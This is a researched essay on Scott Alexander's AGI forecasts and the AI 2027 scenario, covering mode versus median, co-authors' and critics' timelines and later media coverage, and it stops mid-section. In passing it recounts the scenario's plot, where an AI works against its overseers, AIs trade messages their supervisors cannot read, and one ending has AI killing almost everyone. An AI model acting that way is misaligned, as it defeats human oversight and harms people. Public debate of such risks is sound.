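# Scott Alexander's AGI timeline and the AI 2027 scenario

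## What AI 2027 predicted and what its date meant

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows an imaginary company that automates its own research during 2027 and by the end of that year has built an AI much better than any human at every mental task. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of its five named authors. He and the project's leader both expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at almost any mental work, to arrive later than 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but put the chance of AGI by the end of it at less than half.

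### Who wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a blog post guessing at the next five years of AI, and it held up well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs among the post's successes. The other authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecasts chip production. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo and these three wrote the content, and Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style.

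Alexander joined the project in October 2024, part-time and unpaid, to help with writing and publicity. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he could not "take credit for the forecast itself". Lifland gave a similar account in August 2026 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else but rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and probably had a lot to do with its success. Lifland had written the first draft in early 2024, before Alexander joined, with a timeline close to what Kokotajlo expected at the time, so Alexander's own probabilities had no part in the original choice of date.

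### What happens, and when

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito or edit a spreadsheet but often make mistakes. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds enormous datacentres and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, this AI lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. By late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal a copy of it.

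*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines and dates the four milestones that the plot follows from here. OpenBrain reaches the first in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. The definition requires that the company be able to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each copy finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as that engineer. Deciding which experiments are worth running does not count as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such a system would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results meant.

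In August 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything the best human researcher does, and the estimated speed-up in AI research rises to 25 times. An AI vastly better than any human at AI research follows in November, with a speed-up of 250 times. Artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December. In his launch post, Alexander describes the same sequence with rougher dates, as an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, passes the human level in mid-2027, and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

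Robots and factories follow, and by about 2029 machines run most of the economy. AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company and government officials votes to slow down after signs that the AI is working against them. If they don't slow down, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If they do, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and people survive, though Lifland told AXRP that this ending needs a fair amount of luck.

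The authors considered the chapters up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends stop being straight once AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors described that pace as roughly their median guess and thought progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster.

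### Mode, median and percentile

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 spreads her beliefs about the arrival of AGI as follows. The numbers are made up.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 10% | 32% |
| 2029 | 7% | 39% |
| 2030 | 5% | 44% |
| 2031 | 4% | 48% |
| 2032 | 3% | 51% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 69% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% | 85% |
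| After 2060, or never | 15% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, the single year to which she gives the highest probability, 16%. (The row for 2033–2040 has more, but it covers eight years.) She thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year. Her median is 2032, five years after the mode, because that is when the running total passes 50%.

Percentiles work like the median, but with a different cut-off. The running total reaches 20% late in 2027, so AGI arriving then would be faster than about 80% of the outcomes she considers possible. Alexander used "80th percentile fast" in this sense to describe *AI 2027*. She can call 2027 both her best single guess and an unusually fast outcome without contradiction.

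The probability she puts on late dates pushes her median later. If she became certain that AGI would arrive by the end of 2032, and scaled up her remaining probabilities to total 100%, her median would drop to the first half of 2028 while her mode stayed at 2027. The median depends on how much probability lies in the tail, but beyond a certain point it doesn't matter how far out that probability lies. Moving her last 15% from the 2070s to the 2170s would change neither her median nor her mode.

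AI forecasts tend to be lopsided like this because AGI cannot arrive before today but could be delayed for decades. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on when a superhuman coder might arrive, show how the long tail of later dates arises. One of their two models starts with the date when AI should max out RE-Bench, a test of realistic AI research tasks, and adds time for each thing the test leaves out, such as handling huge codebases or working without anyone to check the results. Lifland's median estimate for that last gap was six months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 45 months.

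The model treats most of these gaps as lognormal, meaning that their lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The most likely value of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ measures the spread. Lifland's range implies a σ of about 1.57, so the most likely length of a gap with a median of six months is only about two weeks. Someone who plans on the most likely length for each of several such gaps in a row will usually finish late.

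The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", according to the PDF edition. A story written that way easily leaves out delays that are each unlikely, even when at least one of them is quite likely to happen. Lifland described a related problem to AXRP, which is that choosing only the most likely event for each month produces too few strange events. He said the team tried to correct for this but probably didn't go far enough.

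### How 2027 stayed in the title

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began in January 2024. It had been 2027 since he joined OpenAI in late 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which reprints his public statements. He still gave 2027 in January 2025. In February, two months before publication, he announced that his median had moved to 2028, citing mainly the argument from benchmarks and gaps that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing.

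The team kept the scenario's 2027 date. Alexander wrote in the launch post that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that the date would have been "annoying to change". Lifland confirmed the second reason, telling AXRP that moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He added that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year.

He also explained that the team wrote the published timelines forecast late in the process, mainly to set out its reasoning, and did not get 2027 from a model and then write a story to fit it. The model results were still consistent with that date. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that, in every version they ran, 2027 was among the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive.

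The scenario is faster than its authors' median forecasts mostly because its intelligence explosion starts earlier, and much less because the explosion is shorter. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, four months later than in the scenario, though their 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Someone who found the events believable but the dates too early could therefore keep most of the scenario and move the dates back.

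### What the front page disclosed

*AI 2027* calls its scenario a "best guess" in the second sentence of the front page. A footnote there, present at launch, says that Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues disagreed somewhat about timelines, that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the story's, and that the scenario "depicts something like our mode". On 22 November 2025 they added a paragraph to the main text repeating this distinction between mode and median "to prevent misunderstandings".

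"Somewhat longer" covered quite different numbers, and they are easy to muddle because the forecasters were not all forecasting the same event. Some gave dates for the superhuman coder. Others gave dates for AGI, which the AI Futures Project now pins down as TED-AI, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI: a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The team's newer forecasts replace the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, the point at which, as the AI Futures Project puts it, a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No median from April 2025 uses that milestone.)

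| Forecaster, April 2025 | Milestone | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | none given |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | none given |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Of the forecasters in this table, only Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote the scenario. Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines supplement, and FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts for it. Alexander's launch post applies Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 to "the intelligence explosion", while the AI Futures Project's later record treats it as his median for AGI. The difference matters little because the two fall within months of each other in the scenario.

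Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder has a long tail. The early end of his range is four years before his median, and the late end is more than twenty years after it. His two models had given medians of 2027 and 2028. He settled on 2030 because he thought the models might be missing something, and because other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later results. He then added a year to estimate when AGI would arrive.

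The only source for Larsen's and Dean's medians is Alexander's remark in the launch post that the other members of the team, himself included, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s". The AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts covers only Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose medians for AGI moved towards each other while they wrote. In January 2024 Kokotajlo's was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038, but by publication they were three years apart.

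## What Alexander said in April 2025

On the day *AI 2027* came out, Alexander said in his launch post and on a podcast that the scenario was faster than he expected. He didn't give his median year in either.

### The podcast

On 3 April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo. It runs just over three hours, according to Metacast's 2025 listing. Alexander's probability comes up shortly before 1:24, during an argument about how quickly a superintelligence could develop new technology.

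Patel had brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks people survive in harsh places mainly because of knowledge built up over generations, so a clever European stranded in Australia could starve surrounded by food. Alexander replied that Aboriginal people had a 50,000-year head start, and that a team of modern ethnobotanists would need much less time to work out which plants were safe. Patel then contrasted a future where the economy grows very fast but still through trial and error with one where someone looks up six months later and sees a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors, blocking the sun.

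While arguing that even a Dyson sphere built within five years would look like a continuous development in retrospect, Alexander interrupted himself to say he thought there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". He said the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate and "not my median estimate", but that he found it "extremely plausible" and worth preparing for. He said he was defending it against a hypothetical sceptic who says "absolutely not, no way". Patel later moved on to the plot of the scenario without asking Alexander what his median was.

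Alexander doesn't give a year for his median anywhere in the interview, though summaries of this remark often imply one. It is also unclear what the 20% covers. He was talking about technology after superintelligence, so he may have meant the whole schedule, including the robots, or he may have been thinking mainly of AGI in 2027. If he meant the whole schedule, his probability for AGI by the end of 2027 must have been at least 20%. For example, a 30% chance of AGI in 2027, followed by a two-in-three chance that the economy changes as fast as in the story, would give 20% for the whole schedule.

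### The launch post

In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He said he was one of the team members with medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", who also expected automation to go more slowly. He suggested thinking of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", faster than the team's median but one the team didn't feel safe ruling out.

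The percentile in the post expresses the same 20% that Alexander gave Patel, although he was speaking for the team in the post and for himself on the podcast. It fits Alexander's view better than that of Kokotajlo, whose median was only about a year later than the AI 2027 scenario.

The range of dates covers several people's forecasts, so Alexander's median for AGI could have been anywhere in it. Lifland's was 2031, which is enough on its own to explain "early 2030s".

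The 20% figure doesn't determine his median either. Suppose he meant a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, about 2.75 years away. If he thought the chance of AGI arriving each month, given that it hadn't already, was constant, reaching 50% would take about 3.1 times as long as reaching 20% (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8), and his median would be in late 2033. If he thought that monthly chance started near zero and rose steadily, reaching 50% would take about 1.8 times as long (the square root of 3.1), and his median would be in early 2030. Both assumptions are reasonable, and he didn't say which was closer to his view.

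In a June 2026 footnote to *My AI Opinions*, Alexander cited both April statements as evidence that he hadn't changed his mind. They show that he thought from the start that the scenario was fast. But neither statement gives a year to compare with the median of 2034 he was giving by June 2026.

### When AGI arrives and how fast the economy changes

In one sentence of his launch post, Alexander said he expected the intelligence explosion to come later than in the scenario, and automation to go more slowly afterwards. These are separate questions, because AGI could arrive in 2027 and take ten years to transform the economy while factories are built, or arrive in 2035 and transform it within months.

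He discussed both stages in a follow-up post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a list of topics where working on the scenario had changed his thinking. One was the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that happens inside datacentres before AI has changed much outside them.

He wrote that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and things like regulation and the time it takes to build factories to slow the automation of the economy. In their view, AI would then get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the extra chips to get a little smarter again, and the whole process would take decades.

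In the scenario, better algorithms compensate for the first bottleneck by getting more out of the same chips. Alexander attributed about half of the progress since 2020 to algorithms. If that half went ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, AI would still improve five times as fast overall.

Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, but then the explosion can't start until AI is already smarter than human researchers. Alexander thought this was partly right. The team responded that AI could still help in smaller ways before then, for example by thinking faster than a human researcher. They had also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Each small gain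 would help produce the next, and the team calculated that this would lead to superintelligence in about a year.

"Somewhat faster" is weak support for such a short takeoff, so a lot depends on how well the gains compound. But Alexander didn't object to any of these steps, and he listed the argument among the things that had changed his thinking, so he probably accepted most of it at the time. He was less comfortable with it later, writing in *My AI Opinions* that he couldn't fully understand Kokotajlo's argument that limited computing power wouldn't slow algorithmic progress.

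If the intelligence explosion happens in software first, full superintelligences start work on an otherwise unchanged economy, without waiting for slightly smarter AIs to automate it bit by bit.

Alexander had doubts about this. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he uses the historical comparison of Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, good people in charge, and plenty of experience building and staffing factories.

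Alexander thought superintelligences would have similar advantages. Investors would pay for the factories, and governments would help because they feared falling behind China. Getting existing plants wouldn't be hard, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. For these reasons, he found a three-year conversion believable. In the scenario it takes one year, and he wrote that he was sceptical of that but could "only object based on vague heuristics", while Kokotajlo and the other forecasters had "done their homework".

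Alexander could have made a stronger objection than he did. He told Patel that the bomber programme was the fastest conversion the team could find in history, and the forecast divides that record time by three. The argument for doing so is that the wartime effort was a "comedy of errors", full of silly mistakes a superintelligence wouldn't make, and that an arms race would clear away the bureaucracy. That could well save time, but how much is a guess. The target is also enormous. The forecast has factories making a million robots a month about a year after the superintelligences set out to get them, while a plant making a bomber an hour around the clock produces roughly 700 a month.

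Patel objected that a bomber was much simpler than a humanoid robot. Alexander answered that the factories of the 1940s were much simpler too. Patel guessed that an economy of robots could keep going without humans by about 2040. Kokotajlo summed up the disagreement as ten years against one, and said he and Patel agreed on the basic process of learning by building things.

If converting industry took three years, as at Willow Run, the fully automated economy would be delayed from about 2029 to about 2031, but AGI would still arrive in 2027. So Alexander's doubts about factories can't explain why his AGI date was later than the scenario's, and he gave no other explanation in April 2025. He said that in their arguments, when he asked Kokotajlo whether the team had taken something into account, Kokotajlo would nearly always say there was a supplement on it. Otherwise, Kokotajlo would agree that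 it was one reason things could go slower and give ten reasons they could go faster.

Alexander also called himself the only person on the team who was "not a genius forecaster". He said this to explain his 20% estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, compared with Kokotajlo's 70%. That estimate is separate from the 20% he gave to the scenario's pace, but the remark fits the way he talked about timelines. He kept a later date than Kokotajlo's but didn't claim to have refuted the case for the earlier one.

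### Arguing for a scenario he thought 20% likely

A person can consistently defend a forecast they give a 20% chance, as long as they are claiming that people should take it seriously. Patel asked why anyone shouldn't start by giving an intelligence explosion a 0.01% chance and demand extremely strong evidence before raising it. Alexander's 20% is 2,000 times that, but less than half of what someone with a 2027 median would give. Although he thought the scenario would probably turn out too fast, he was much closer to Kokotajlo than to the sceptic in Patel's question.

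Alexander answered Patel that expecting nothing to happen was not a neutral position. AI had been improving steadily for a long time, he said, and something would have to stop it. Anyone who expects it to stop is also making a prediction and needs a reason for it. This argument doesn't depend on 2027 being the right year. It is a good argument against putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 0.01%, but it is much less help in choosing between 20% and 50%, since AI can keep improving for years without reaching AGI by then.

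In the launch post, Alexander said he hoped the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get critics to say specifically where they disagreed. Three to five years from April 2025 is 2028 to 2030, so even this goal didn't require anyone to accept a 2027 date.

Some of what he wanted readers to learn would be just as useful if the dates were wrong. In the ending where humanity loses control, the AIs stop reasoning in English and start exchanging strings of numbers that their supervisors can't read. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he hoped that researchers deciding whether to allow this would remember that it doomed humanity in the story. He also concluded that a very fast takeoff would leave no time for safety laws or a grassroots campaign, so safety would depend on a few people inside the companies. Preparing for a slower takeoff would help little in that case,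 which is a reason to think about the fast one even if it is only 20% likely.

But he and Kokotajlo also presented *AI 2027* as an attempt to predict the future accurately. Alexander told Patel that telling a concrete story was the easy part and that "the hard part is we also want to be right". Kokotajlo called it an "epistemic project", meant to predict the future as well as the team could. About an hour before Alexander's remark about 20%, Kokotajlo had said that they were trying to make the scenario "sort of like our median guess". A listener could reasonably have taken "our" to include Alexander.

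Alexander's own wording made this more likely. When Patel doubted that huge numbers of AIs could quickly learn to work together, Alexander replied that the team expected "decades of progress" to happen within one year, "2027 or 2028". He said "we estimated" that superintelligence could convert factories three times as fast as wartime America, though in writing he called himself sceptical of that claim. He did say that he had argued with Kokotajlo about it. Asked when AI would write blog posts as good as his, he guessed that it would happen when AI agents became good, and he used the scenario's date for that, late 2026.

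"We" in these passages seems to mean the team or the scenario. Alexander described himself to Patel as its "celebrity spokesperson", and in the launch post he compared his part in the interview to that of a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert. It is normal for a spokesperson to speak this way, but it works only if the audience knows which opinions are his own. Readers of the launch post found out quickly. His summary begins "we think" and has AI passing the human level in mid-2027, and in the next paragraph he asks whether the team really believes it. Podcast listeners had to wait 83 minutes for the distinction, which he made in a few sentences in the middle of a point about Dyson spheres.

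Alexander disclosed his view on the first day, but he made it easy to miss. Readers who noticed the gap between his view and the scenario weren't always reassured by it. One contributor to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that nobody associated with the scenario, except maybe Jurkovic, seemed to expect things to go as fast as it depicted.

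## How co-authors and critics responded to the gap

Within weeks of publication, critics had noticed that *AI 2027* used dates its authors didn't expect to be right. Most critics wrote about the team as a whole or about Kokotajlo, and Alexander's own forecast hardly came up. Most of the team's replies concerned Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians.

### Harms and the unlucky surprises

Max Harms was the LessWrong contributor who thought nobody on the project expected such a pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, also published his comments. He was a friendly critic who was telling lots of people to read the scenario, and his own most likely date for humanity losing control was 2028, only slightly later than the story's. He also pointed out that forecasts on the sites Metaculus and Manifold showed the same pattern as the authors' forecasts, with a peak around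 the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms attributed the gap to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take by imagining every step going to plan. A war over Taiwan or a harsh new law could delay AI more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast. He saw no way to prevent that, but wished the authors had warned of it somewhere more visible than a footnote.

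He had named Nikola Jurkovic as a possible exception, but Jurkovic replied that he didn't expect things to go that fast either. His median for AGI was the second half of 2028, though the story was close to the path he thought most likely.

Alexander made the same argument about shocks a few weeks after the launch, in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a survey of reactions that he wrote or co-wrote for the AI Futures Project's blog. A reader had written an alternative scenario in which a market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The survey answered that if three such shocks each have a 30% chance, none belongs in a story made of likely events, but at least one will probably happen. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

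This explains well why a forecaster's median is later than her mode, but not why Alexander's date was later than Kokotajlo's, since both faced the same risk of wars and crashes. Some shocks also matter less than they seem to. The survey discusses an estimate that tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI datacentre by 15–17%, but notes that the computing power of the largest AIs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, six weeks of growth makes up the difference.

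The survey reduces Harms's view of the pace to "Maybe things will take slightly longer" and doesn't respond to it. It also omits his complaint about the footnote, Alexander's median, and Alexander's 20% figure.

But it does contain a joke about the scenario's accuracy. The researcher Jan Kulveit had bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, with judges to decide in April 2028. The team would win $800 if he was wrong and pay him $100 if he was right. The writer, probably Alexander, said he hated to disagree with Kokotajlo but that the team was "basically giving money away". The team would break even with about an 11% chance of winning, so anyone who meant this literally would have put the chance lower. A chance that low is compatible with a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in the story, because a scenario can get the pace right and many other things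 wrong.

The team also bet $100 at even odds that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Lifland's median forecast was 2030, so by his estimate the team was more likely to lose than win.

### What supports a story that no author expected

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. He noted in passing that the scenario was not any author's median forecast. They argued only that 2027 was a plausible year. He suspected that the project had spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

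If titotal was right, readers could not treat the story as what five well-informed people expected to happen. Its dates depended on the argument that 2027 was plausible, and the timelines model was the most detailed version of that argument. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid him a $500 bounty. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". An updated version of the model had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

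Those percentages cover only the first milestone. In the scenario, that milestone is reached by March 2027 and superintelligence follows in December, so the chance of the whole schedule must be lower.

Some readers were surprised to learn how little the scenario depended on the timelines model. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Kokotajlo recalled that the team had used the model mostly as a check, and would have rewritten the scenario if the results had persuaded them that 2027 wasn't plausible. He had also explained the difference between his mode and his median to the journalist Kevin Roose, and "didn't expect people to make such a big deal of this".

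The team's modelling supported the weaker claim Alexander had made to Patel, that nobody should rule out 2027. It was never meant to show that AGI would probably arrive that year.

### Lunt's suspicion and Lifland's concession

In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the programmer Taylor Lunt wrote that listening to several of the authors had led him to believe that they "don't intuitively believe their own estimates". When Lifland asked what he meant, Lunt said his impression probably had to do with how the team had communicated its timelines. He added that if he thought everyone he loved would die in about two years, he would behave differently from the authors.

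Lunt didn't say which authors he meant. He had heard the Patel interview, so Alexander's doubts may have contributed to his impression that they lacked conviction, but the authors may simply have been describing their real medians. None of them had told the public to expect death within two years. Lunt thought they had because he believed Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 after publication, in response to criticism. Kokotajlo had announced the change two months before the launch.

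Lifland's own expectations differed considerably from the scenario he co-wrote. Lunt had listed about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI would not have fully automated AI research and that no Chinese spies would have stolen a model. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list "in the median case". He said that when *AI 2027* came out, it was roughly his "80th percentile" for aggressive timelines, the same percentile Alexander used in the launch post. Kokotajlo told Lunt that if his point was that timelines were longer than 2027, "we actually all agree on that".

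They still disagreed about how much longer it would take. Kokotajlo thought a superhuman coder would probably arrive within about five years, and said the rest of the team thought it would probably arrive within about ten. Lunt guessed 2050 but called his guess almost worthless.

Lunt also worried about 2028. If none of the predicted catastrophe had happened by then, he wrote, people might take AI safety as seriously as they took the 2012 apocalypse theory in 2013. Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern". He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty about timelines clearer in the original release, or taken the time to move the story later, for example once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028. He was speaking for himself and hadn't checked the comment with his co-authors. (Lunt, writing to Kokotajlo in the same discussion, refers to this exchange as one he had with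 "Eli".)

Lunt didn't think more disclaimers would have helped. He thought AI 2027 had enough, but that the month-by-month story and 193 pages of research gave an impression of certainty. He compared it to a man who says he is highly uncertain when he will die, but estimates a particular Thursday in 2073 at three seconds past 4:18 pm. Lifland replied that the team had to write for several audiences at once, and that many people had taken the forecast too seriously and many others not seriously enough.

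Both of them had a point. This kind of forecast requires guesswork, and a detailed guess is easier to argue with than a vague one. But a reader can't tell from the level of detail how likely the authors think the forecast is, so they needed to give the probability as prominently as the date.

Kokotajlo told Lunt that the team had already tried to make the footnote about medians more prominent by moving it from a sentence in the introduction to the title. Lunt said he had laughed when someone pointed the footnote out to him, because it was so small and easy to miss. He also said he didn't think the team had "actually misrepresented anything".

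### The January 2026 headlines

In January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model, several newspapers and magazines reported that the authors were pushing back their predictions. One of the worst of these articles was *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc. It opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but nothing like that happens in the scenario until 2030, and then in only one of its two endings. The article also says that he now expected superintelligence in 2034.

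The AI Futures Project published a correction later that month, which also covered articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some of the articles had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Most had also compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's central results or with Kokotajlo's new median, which made the change look much bigger than it was.

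The model's website showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, whose timelines were shorter. Lifland told AXRP that the graphs had been labeled as showing his estimates, but the team still switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

The size of the delay depends on which dates are compared. The dates here are Kokotajlo's for AGI, except the last, which Inc gave for superintelligence.

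| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Old mode with Inc's date | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

Kokotajlo did move his forecast later, by about two and a half years over nine months. A newspaper could have reported that change accurately, and it would still have been newsworthy.

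The Guardian was more careful than Inc. Its article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. This caveat was still too weak, because all of the authors, including Kokotajlo, had medians later than 2027. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but "tricky", and accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

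None of this was about Alexander, whose median was still unpublished. The talk of delay did not last. By November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting for Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Lunt's worry about 2028 may come true, but it assumed that 2027 would look like an obvious mistake by then, which no longer seems safe to assume.

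### The title

One critic, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, later said on LessWrong that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if the critic had complained before the launch. In the survey the team held to choose a name, Kokotajlo's first two choices were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027", though its web address also contained the year.

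Another commenter, who thought the team's timelines too aggressive, told him not to worry about the title, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI looked transformative by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism if it didn't. That is a fair point about their reputation, but it doesn't help a reader in 2025 who wants to know what the authors believed.

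Kokotajlo had a better defence of his own honesty. Asked in mid-2025 whether the team had really thought the timeline was that short, he said that he had. The team finished the draft in December 2024, when his median was still 2027. The gap between his median and the scenario opened over the following months, during editing. This defence doesn't cover Alexander, who has given no sign that he ever had a 2027 median.

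In the same discussion, another commenter suggested, in defence of all the authors, that they might have thought there was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027, about a hundred times what most people seemed to believe, and wanted people to think it through. The authors who gave figures put the chance well above 10%. Alexander said 20%, Lifland's "80th percentile" implies about the same, and Kokotajlo's figure was higher still. Larsen's and Dean's probabilities aren't on record.

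The original questioner replied that most people don't know what to do with a 10% chance of disaster. They round it down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will", so publicising one dated scenario leads them to expect it. When 2027 passes without it, they will either have forgotten the scenario or use its failure to dismiss other warnings. The Inc article is a good example of rounding up, because it turned a most likely year into an announcement of doom.

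Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the scenario had received far more attention than he expected, around his 90th percentile, and that its name was one reason so much of that attention went to the date. Some people were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the team's median. But he thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly.

The launch-day disclosures rebut the charge of dishonesty but only weakly address the complaint about the title, because far more people see a title than read a footnote, a second blog post, or the transcript of a three-hour podcast. Even Lunt, who had worked through the takeoff forecast, got Kokotajlo's median wrong.

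Explaining the date took much less work than moving the whole plot to 2028 would have. Nearly eight months after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues finally added an explanation of fewer than thirty words to the main text, with a link to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms.

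## Alexander's June 2026 estimates and the team's revised forecasts

Alexander published his AGI estimates in *My AI Opinions* on 11 June 2026, fourteen months after the scenario came out. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He wrote the post after a "minor spat" with an unnamed person who had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, because he wanted a list he could refer people to.

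He also estimated how long several later developments would take, counting from the arrival of AGI.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Superhuman gap: until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Diffusion gap: until AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | none given |
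| Until AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

These figures assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. But Alexander gave a 40% chance that the US and China would agree to a well-designed pause before humans lost the ability to stop a hostile AI. Such a pause could come before AGI, so he expected AGI somewhat later than the dates in the table.

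Alexander also described a "modal scenario" for readers who found his estimates too probabilistic, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, AI becomes able to do a century of technological work in a year, and economic output rises sharply.

In the strict sense, though, 2031 can hardly be his modal year. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he put 25% on the first year and a half after the post, or about 16% per year. He put the next 25% on the seven years from 2028 to 2034, an average of 3.6% per year. To be more likely than 2027, 2031 would need more than four times that average. His percentages imply that 2027 is the single most likely year, so he probably meant a typical course of events.

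### Why his median was 2034

Alexander thought AI was in one sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, since it could answer quantum physics questions. But it still got confused, made things up, showed little initiative and had a poor grasp of its situation.

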